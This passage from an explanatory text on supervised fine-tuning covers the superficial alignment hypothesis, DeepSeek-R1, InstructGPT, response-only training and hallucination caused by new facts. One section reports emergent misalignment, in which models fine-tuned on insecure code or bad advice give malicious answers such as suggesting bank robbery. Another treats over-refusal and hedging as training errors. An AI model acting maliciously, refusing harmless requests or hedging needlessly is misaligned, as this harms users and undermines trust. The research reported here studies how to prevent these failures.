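The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They measured accuracy, then asked GPT-4o which model's response was better, giving it the same instructions that LIMA's judges had received.

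| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o's preference on GSM8K | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Accuracy on questions that need several steps of lookup | 21% | 36% |
| GPT-4o's preference on those questions | 20% | 57% |

On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-4o almost always preferred the LIMA model's answers, although that model was right only a third as often as the task model. The task model had learned GSM8K's format, a bare chain of sub-questions and answers followed by a result, while the LIMA model wrote like a chatbot. GPT-4o had to choose the answer that would best satisfy the person who had posed the question, and it wasn't told to check the working. On the other task, it preferred the more accurate model, so preference judgements can reflect accuracy. How often they do seems to depend on the task, which matters for LIMA because its headline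 result is based on such judgements.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of task data, up to 10,000 examples, and sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the largest amount of data tested. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each further gain required multiplying the amount of data. This supports the hypothesis about format, but is evidence against the wider claim that a small set of examples is enough to bring out everything a model can do.

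One of their results is consistent with both views. They trained a model on multi-step questions that contained no recent news, then asked it about 100 events from after Llama-3's training data ended. It answered 32% of direct questions correctly, compared with 8% for the base model. Since the added data didn't mention the events, the model must have been guessing better or producing knowledge that the base model had but failed to produce.

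### Measuring how much is superficial

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means, and two later projects proposed measurable definitions. Chen and colleagues based theirs on the model's structure, counting as superficial whatever the output layer alone could learn from the tuned model. To measure this, they kept a base model's internal layers fixed and retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, to match the tuned model's probabilities as closely as possible.

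For Llama-2, the new output layer recovered 58% of the tuned model's gain on GSM8K, 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and all of its gain on tests of harmful and toxic replies. The new layer matched the tuned model almost perfectly for the first ten or so tokens and less well after that. The chat versions of Llama-2 were trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the figures reflect the combined effect of both stages.

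Chen and colleagues illustrate what was missing with a problem that asks for the total price of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices per dozen and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", as the tuned model does, and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but it gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The change of style helped because writing out each product gave the model something to build on, but adding the products correctly required more than the output layer could supply.

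Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured information instead. Take a task T, a score δ that a model should reach on it, and a pretrained model with parameters θ. They define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra parameters, all of which count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

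The training examples take little space to store because the program compresses them with the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is the SFT loss in different units. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the length.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones that worked. They tested base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

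Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer both critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that more data keeps raising accuracy, but a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it very well takes a long one. The definition allows for that by including δ. Retraining the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider it a poor way to find out what a model already contains.

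They also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, the post-training included GSM8K training data, which could explain some of the drop in program length.

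This definition makes the hypothesis testable but changes its subject, because it measures how much information an adaptation adds and not whether that information concerns style. It also sets no limit above which an adaptation stops being superficial, so the result is a curve instead of the yes or no that people had expected.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 maths problems, divided them by whether the final answer was right, and trained several models on each set. On five maths tests, the models trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones, in line with what Kopiczko and colleagues had found. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before it was trained on wrong solutions to them, and 34.6% afterwards.

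Yu and colleagues argue that the models learned a way of working, such as splitting up a problem and keeping a long derivation going, more than any particular fact. Whether that is a format or an ability depends partly on how the terms are defined. If step-by-step working counts as a format, the hypothesis holds and format matters a great deal in mathematics; if it counts as an ability, then SFT can teach abilities, or at least bring them out reliably for the first time.

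They also found that 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four each. Diversity mattered more in LIMA because its model had to handle recipes, letters and short stories, while one way of working suits nearly every maths problem.

### A reasoning model without demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT on demonstrations, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to readable and unreadable working, which helps explain why the reasoning was hard to read.

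R1-Zero did learn to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags. The prompt specified this format, and the model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning in the right tags. RL can therefore teach a layout if someone can write a rule for it, but R1-Zero's training had no rule for clear prose.

People shaped the style of the several thousand starting examples for DeepSeek-R1, though most of the mathematics came from R1-Zero. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style and translated passages that mixed languages into the language of the question. Because R1-Zero's closing summaries gave only the final answer, the language model also wrote a short solution for the user to read.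 Annotators then checked the results.

SFT on these examples, again starting from the base model, produced a version called Dev1. RL on reasoning tasks turned it into Dev2, and further SFT and RL led to the finished R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (SFT on starting examples) | Dev2 (after RL) | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests scored by an AI judge | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
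| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The starting examples account for most of the improvement on IFEval. A program scores that test, so a judge's taste in style can't explain the gain. Dev1 did worse than R1-Zero in mathematics and science, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Still, Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, far above R1-Zero's 15.6% at the start of training, so a few thousand demonstrations had taught Dev1 much of R1-Zero's way of working as well as a more readable style.

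SFT didn't settle everything about format. The model still mixed languages in its reasoning during the RL that followed, so the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but the team accepted that because people found the output easier to read. The largest single gain on AlpacaEval, from 62.1 to 87.6, came in the final round of RL, which included rewards from a model trained on preferences between responses.

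## How demonstrations teach a model to read instructions

People seldom spell out everything they want, so anyone who writes a demonstration first has to decide what the request means. Take an invented one: "Give me a quick pasta recipe for two. No cream." One writer responds:

> Boil 200 g of spaghetti. Melt 40 g of butter in a pan and stir in a ladleful of the cooking water. Toss in the pasta with 50 g of grated parmesan and plenty of black pepper.

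Another writes:

> Boil 200 g of spaghetti. Meanwhile, soften three sliced garlic cloves in four tablespoons of olive oil with a pinch of chilli. Toss in the pasta with chopped parsley.

Both writers measured out pasta for two and picked a dish that takes about 15 minutes, but they read "No cream" differently. The first assumed the person didn't want a creamy sauce, and used butter and cheese. The second thought the person might not be able to digest dairy, and left all of it out.

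The training data include the second recipe but not that thought. Training raises the probability of "garlic" and "olive oil" after this request, just as it would if the writer had simply liked garlic. Only other demonstrations can separate the two explanations. If the data contain many requests that rule out one dairy product, and the responses consistently avoid all dairy, a model that learns this pattern will have a lower loss than one that only makes garlic more likely.

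A third writer might ask whether the person avoids all dairy or only cream. The question is useful if a wrong guess could make someone ill, but otherwise it is a nuisance. Suppose 60% of writers use cheese, 30% avoid dairy and 10% ask. A model that matches those shares will respond with a question 10% of the time, whether or not the person has an allergy.

Contradictory requests raise the same difficulty. If someone asks for a complete explanation in one sentence, the writer can put the length limit first and produce a single long sentence, or put completeness first and produce three paragraphs. The model is trained on the writer's choice, but the demonstration doesn't include a rule for settling the next conflict.

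Ouyang and colleagues wrote some rules for the labelers who evaluated InstructGPT. A good output answered the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and asked for clarification if the instruction was too confusing. It didn't invent context, such as saying in an email reply that the user was busy that day, unless the task required invention, as an email to Socrates would. But labelers writing demonstrations skipped requests whose purpose was very unclear, so the training set probably had few examples of asking for clarification. Labelers marked about 5% of the demonstration requests as ambiguous and 26% as containing an explicit constraint unrelated to safety.

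One of the published demonstrations answers a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe gives almost no quantities. The labeler listed nine ingredients without amounts, separated by commas, and misspelled the first. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking step. InstructGPT, after RL, also added a baking step, but then wrote a list with invented amounts, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef. The labeler may have believed that a shopping list should contain only what the recipe supplies, or may have been in a hurry, and the demonstration doesn't show which.

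### What SFT achieved in InstructGPT

Labelers liked plain GPT-3's responses to customer requests least. GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt did better, the SFT model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the RL models did best. Labelers preferred InstructGPT, the final RL version, to the SFT model in about 73% of comparisons.

OpenAI used the same tests to compare the demonstrations with the FLAN and T0 research datasets. It fine-tuned a separate copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model in 26.8%, although the SFT model had trained on roughly one eightieth as many examples. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

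These tests somewhat favoured the demonstrations, because the requests came from customers using early InstructGPT models and people who had produced the training data also judged the outputs. But labelers who had produced no training data ranked the GPT-3, SFT and RL models in much the same order, and results were similar on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3.

Labelers also recorded whether each output attempted the right task and met explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. The RL models did better than GPT-3 on both, but this gain combines the effects of SFT and RL. Automatic tests show the effect of SFT alone more clearly. In SST, the model judges whether a snippet of text is positive or negative, and in DROP, it answers questions about a passage that often require counting or comparing. The researchers ran each test with the request alone and again with worked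 examples before it.

| Test and model | GPT-3, request alone | SFT, request alone | GPT-3, with examples | SFT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, smallest model (accuracy) | 59.2% | 87.3% | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| SST, largest model (accuracy) | 89.8% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| DROP, largest model (word overlap with the correct answer) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 35.3 | 35.9 |

SFT raised the smallest model's accuracy on SST slightly more than adding 15 worked examples to the prompt did. Labelers had written sentiment tasks, so this task wasn't entirely new to the model. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 handled the request nearly as well before SFT as after it. On DROP, the score without examples fell after SFT, but with examples the models before and after SFT scored about the same. The SFT model could evidently still do the task, so the lower score probably came from how it interpreted the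 question or phrased its answer.

The evidence on unfamiliar kinds of request is informal and comes from the final RL model, InstructGPT. More than 96% of the data were in English and very little was code, yet the model wrote a French story about a time-travelling frog and explained, not quite correctly, what a list in a computer program was for. When asked in Swedish for the same frog story, it wrote one mostly in English, but called the frog "the groda", using the Swedish word. The output fit the task but not the unstated expectation that the story be in Swedish. Ouyang and colleagues say the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

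InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. They suspect that the training data contained few requests with a false premise. The model also hedged on a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers partly blame the comparison stage for the hedging. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to score hedged answers higher in general. If they are right, more careful demonstrations alone would not have prevented the hedging.

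### Training on responses without requests

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 examples used for LIMA, with every request replaced by an empty string. This changed the loss from −ln p(response | request) to −ln p(response), so training could teach the model what responses look like but not which response belongs to which request.

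They then gave the model ordinary requests, had an AI judge compare its answers with those of a model trained on the complete pairs, and corrected the results for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of the time, and the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

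Some responses restate the question they answer, which could have given the model the missing instruction. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses start this way. They removed most of the restatements, retrained OLMo, and got 43.3%.

The base model can apparently match requests with responses already. For a request x with response y, and a response y′ written for some other request, the researchers checked whether

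p(y | x) > p(y′ | x)

This held in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after SFT on complete pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both probabilities can be tiny, though, and a base model may give a much higher probability to text that isn't a response, such as another request. Training on responses alone raises the probability of responses in general, and the model's existing ability to match responses to requests then favours a suitable one.

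A good range of responses turned out not to be necessary either. Hewitt and colleagues trained separate models on five narrow tasks, this time with the requests included, and compared them with the model trained on LIMA:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
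| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems gave a prose explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems used the dataset's style mainly for requests that resembled maths problems. It answered other requests normally, except that it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which is how the dataset marks its answers. The model trained on chess games answered almost every request with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it behaved differently because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of a response very predictable.

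The researchers even got some instruction following without training. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a factor from three handwritten rules, then rescaled so the probabilities added up to 1. The first rule made the end marker steadily more likely as the response grew, the second raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 fixed words and symbols, and the third penalised repetition. The result won 24.4% of comparisons, or 10.4% without the end-marker rule. The researchers chose the rules and their weights by testing them on separate requests, and they describe only one of their three published answers as really good.

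Win rates of 15–30% are well above the base model's but well below 43%. A model can learn to answer instructions with very little training, but to answer them well it needs suitable responses to learn from.

### What the paired request adds

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with four newer models and three datasets and looked more closely at the remaining gap. They used InFoBench, a test that splits 500 requests into separate requirements and counts how many a response satisfies. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after SFT on complete pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

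One request was for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The Llama model trained on request-response pairs followed this format. The one trained on responses alone wrote sensible questions with bracketed keywords, but it put the keywords first and separated them with commas, errors that someone would notice when using the result. Training on requests together with responses seems to help a model most in learning how strictly to follow the wording.

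A gap of eight points matters more when a request has many requirements. If a model meets each of five requirements 77% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five in 27% of responses. At 69%, it meets all five in 16%. Real failures tend to occur together, so these figures are a rough guide, but they help explain how a model can follow most instructions and still disappoint users who give several at once.

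Even with complete pairs, the SFT model failed to meet more than a fifth of the requirements. It was trained on 52,000 examples with responses by GPT-4, so a shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation. Ouyang and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in InstructGPT, which did worse when a request combined constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Later training can reduce the problem, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on IFEval.

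An and colleagues also found that models trained on responses alone could learn to refuse unsafe requests, which again suggests that pretraining had taught them to recognise what a request was about.

### When narrow examples change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on a dataset of poems can produce a usable assistant, which is surprising but harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying result, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends this experiment.

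Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated this with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it expressed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

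Models trained on any of the sets of wrong answers became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers didn't. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. That may be an artefact of the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the graders classed as incoherent.

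To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues looked for directions in the model's internal activity that became stronger after the training. One of these directions is also active on text by toxic characters. Adding more of it to the original GPT-4o made that model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers more acceptable. On this account, training on thousands of harmful answers makes the model more likely to write as the sort of character who would give them, and that character's views also shape its answers about money and world government. Training on just 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

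Models wrote most of the training examples in this research, so the effect of careless or malicious human writers is less certain. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had produced, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably produce broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on request-and-response pairs that a model generated from the same content did. The pairs differed from the documents in format as well as authorship, and the format may explain the result, since only the pairs present the content as an assistant's own answers.

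Mixing in ordinary data also helps. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a project on reading models' internal states, trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, with everyday chat making up half of each dataset. Only one model showed significant broad misalignment, at 18% (±8 points). Most developers' demonstrations are far more varied, so a few bad ones among thousands are unlikely to have such an effect, though a company that fine-tunes a model on one narrow task has less protection.

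The effect also varies a lot with the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal response to a question to partly predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. As in Hewitt's experiments, what a narrow dataset teaches depends on what the model had already learned.

### How the request changes the lesson

The same response can teach different things depending on the instruction before it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to GSM8K maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both patterns from these examples and also used them in ordinary chat.

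They then trained it on the same questions and answers with the line "You always speak in Spanish" added in front. When tested without that line, the model answered ordinary requests in English, though still often in capitals. When the line added in training was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The loss may explain this, because it pushes less on tokens that already have a high probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question. The push is then 0.99, and training has to make Spanish more likely in general. If the added line raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The model could already produce Spanish on instruction, so the example teaches it little about language, while the capitals, which the line doesn't mention, still get the full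 push. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and found that the log-probabilities of Spanish responses to a neutral prompt soon stopped rising during training.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples. When tested without that line, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. A line describing the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded line that only mentioned writing code did not, so the benefit came from the instruction's meaning. Betley's team had earlier found that the broad effect was much weaker when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. In those examples, the assistant was helping the user rather than slipping flaws into their program.

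The treated models still occasionally gave misaligned answers, and some test-time prompts about writing code brought the broader misalignment back. In GPT-4.1, suppressing Spanish also made the model use capitals less, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The findings on response-only training and inoculation are compatible, although they may seem to disagree about whether the request matters. Hewitt's models could already match responses to requests, so they lost little when the requests were removed from training. In Tan's experiments, the added instruction accounted for something unusual in the response, so the model no longer had to learn it as a general habit. For the same reason, demonstrations can teach a model to fill in what users leave out only if some of the requests leave it out too. If the pasta request had mentioned an intolerance to dairy, the version with olive oil would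 have been easy to predict and would have taught the model very little about what people mean by "No cream".

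## When demonstrations teach a model to decline or say it does not know

Some demonstrations show the assistant declining a request or saying it doesn't know the answer. If a user asks for a way into a neighbour's bank account, the assistant declines because nobody should help with that. If the user asks what the neighbour had for breakfast, it says it doesn't know. Both responses may begin "I'm sorry, but I can't", and the SFT loss handles them in the same way. A writer can decide whether the assistant should decline by reading the request, and the same decision suits any model. But whether it should admit ignorance depends on what the model in training has already learned, which the writer can't see.

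### Declining requests

LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 requests that were toxic or malicious to some degree. Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that refused all or part of each request and explained why. They tested the model on 30 sensitive requests from the test set. It responded safely to 24 of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intent was implicit.

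Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate. With six safe responses out of ten, the true rate could be from about 31% to 83%. No version of LIMA was trained without the 13 examples, so it is unknown how many of the 24 safe responses were due to them. A few examples could plausibly have a large effect, since An and colleagues' models learned to refuse unsafe requests from responses alone. Hidden intent is harder because the model has to infer it before it can apply what it learned about refusing.

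A model can also learn to refuse too broadly, an error called over-refusal. If every request containing the word "kill" in a dataset is about hurting someone, and the response is always a refusal, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word will have the same low loss as one that refuses to help with violence. The first model may refuse to help a user who asks how to kill a frozen program. Writers can counter this by adding the question about the frozen program to the data with an ordinary answer. The word then no longer predicts a refusal, and the model has to use something closer to the purpose of the request.

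The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It refuses 40 harmful requests and 19 harmless ones, so about a third of its refusals are mistaken. A test with only harmful requests would miss those 19.

Writers also disagree about borderline requests. If 30% of them would refuse to explain how lock-picking works, the lowest-loss model refuses 30% of the time. A user who asks twice could get a refusal and then a full explanation. Developers can fix this by having every writer follow the same rule.

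### The writer's knowledge and the model's knowledge

Writers have no fixed rule for when a demonstration should say "I don't know." Suppose they correctly answer 100 factual questions, and the base model knows the answers to 60 of them. For those 60, SFT makes the model more likely to state what it has already learned. For the other 40, it trains the model to state confidently something it has no basis for. The model can lower its loss on these by memorising the 40 facts. It can also become more likely to name a city whenever someone asks where, or a year whenever someone asks when, and that habit will affect its answers to other questions.

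Now suppose the writers answer only 90 of the questions and write "I don't know" for the other ten, six of which the model could have answered:

| | Writer answers | Writer says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 54 examples: the model learns to state it | 6 examples: the model learns to withhold it |
| Model doesn't know | 36 examples: the model learns to guess | 4 examples: the model learns to admit it |

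The writers were honest every time, yet 42 of the 100 examples teach the model the wrong lesson about its own knowledge.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. The Decoder reports his example, in which a fine-tuning dataset asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. This teaches the model to give correct answers if it learned about the film in pretraining, and to answer without knowing if it didn't. Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to read answers off that graph. The people who write demonstrations usually don't know which facts the model has learned.

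Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's argument at greater length and limited it to requests that the model has to answer from memory. A demonstration that summarises or translates a supplied text is safe, because the model can find what it needs in the request, and creative writing doesn't need a factual basis. If the model merely memorises a demonstration of a fact it didn't know, Goldberg considers that harmless but not very useful, since developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. But if the behaviour does carry over, the model has learned to make things up.

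An earlier post by Leo Gao (2021), *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, expresses the problem as a formula. Let h be a fact that the writer knows and the model doesn't, and let x be what the writer says. A model that imitates the writers as well as possible gives x the probability

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

This is the same as sampling a value of h from the model's probabilities and then responding as if it were known.

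Suppose the writers all know when a certain pharmacy closes, but the model can only estimate, with probability 0.5 for 6 o'clock, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 8. The writers state the hour plainly, so the model imitates them best by outputting "It closes at 6", "It closes at 7" or "It closes at 8" with those same probabilities. It never outputs "I'm not sure", because no writer was unsure. If its estimates are accurate, a sampled answer is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Comparing many answers to the same question would reveal the uncertainty, but a user who asks once sees one answer stated as fact.

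Gao considers this the more dangerous error because the model gives no sign that it has guessed. When the model knows more than the writers, it wastes effort instead. Gao's example is a task with a small penalty for using a calculator. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than the writer it imitates will use the calculator too often, and one that is worse won't use it often enough.

Readers of Goldberg's note raised two objections. One argued that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters could add the missing fact, as pretraining does, and nobody says pretraining teaches a model to lie. Another pointed to the InstructGPT results, in which the SFT model made up information less often than GPT-3 did. Those results are weak evidence against Goldberg's argument, because OpenAI measured made-up information on tasks such as summarising, where the request supplies the facts, and Goldberg had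 excluded those tasks. The first objection depends on how SFT handles new facts, which experiments can test.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how new facts in the training data affect hallucination (fluent but false statements). They used Google's base model PaLM 2-S and short questions generated from the public database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

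They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | When the base model was right | Share of questions | Example and correct answer |
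|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some of the random samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

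When asked about Benedict, the model gave plausible answers of the right kind, including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The categories seem sound, since no fine-tuned model later got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples, and trained a model on each for 50 epochs. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, but by the end it could reproduce every answer in its training set. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the Unknown examples made hardly any difference to accuracy. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned them, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were Unknown.

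They also trained models on one category at a time:

| Training examples | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

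The mismatch argument implies that a model will guess when it doesn't know the answer. The result in the fourth row is worse than that, because after long training on Unknown examples, the model also gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

To summarise how accuracy changed during training, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

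accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the fraction of the whole training set that consists of Known examples the model has learned so far, and u is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as learning a Known one raises it. The line is approximate. If half the examples are Unknown and the model has learned the whole training set, the line gives an accuracy of 36.4%, while the measured figure was 38.8%.

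Similar effects appeared on seven types of question that were not in the training data, where the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Teaching a model the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned a general habit of answering without a basis. Long training could instead have disturbed the facts stored in the parameters, and the model's answers would look much the same. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues. After a model learns new facts, it gives the answers from those facts a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

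SFT can add facts, as Goldberg's reader suggested, but it does so slowly and makes other answers worse. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave better results than training on HighlyKnown ones, mostly because the model got 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions right instead of 60.1%. MaybeKnown examples seem to teach a model to produce answers that it only partly knows. Every example had the same simple format, so the choice of facts itself affected the results. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches more than style, although most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

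They tested one model on short questions and didn't mix in other kinds of demonstration. They also trained for fifty epochs, far more than the two Meta used for Llama 2's chat model, so the loss of known facts may be small in ordinary SFT. But stopping early doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. At its best stopping point, the model trained on the half-Unknown mixture still answered every question, and 57% of its answers were wrong.

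### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, investigated what determines a model's answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They reasoned that the model can't connect unfamiliar training questions to their individual answers, at least at first, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among those examples. If it ignores the question, its loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on these probabilities for unfamiliar questions after training.

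They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second towards an even split between B and C. The second model learned this split because it gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per question, on the unfamiliar training questions, compared with ln 4, or 1.386, for guessing evenly among all four letters.

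The researchers then used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, to see whether "I don't know" could become the default. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by counting how many of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong, and trained three models:

- The first got the correct answer to every training question. On unfamiliar test questions, it gave more and more wrong answers.
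- The second got "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest. It said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.
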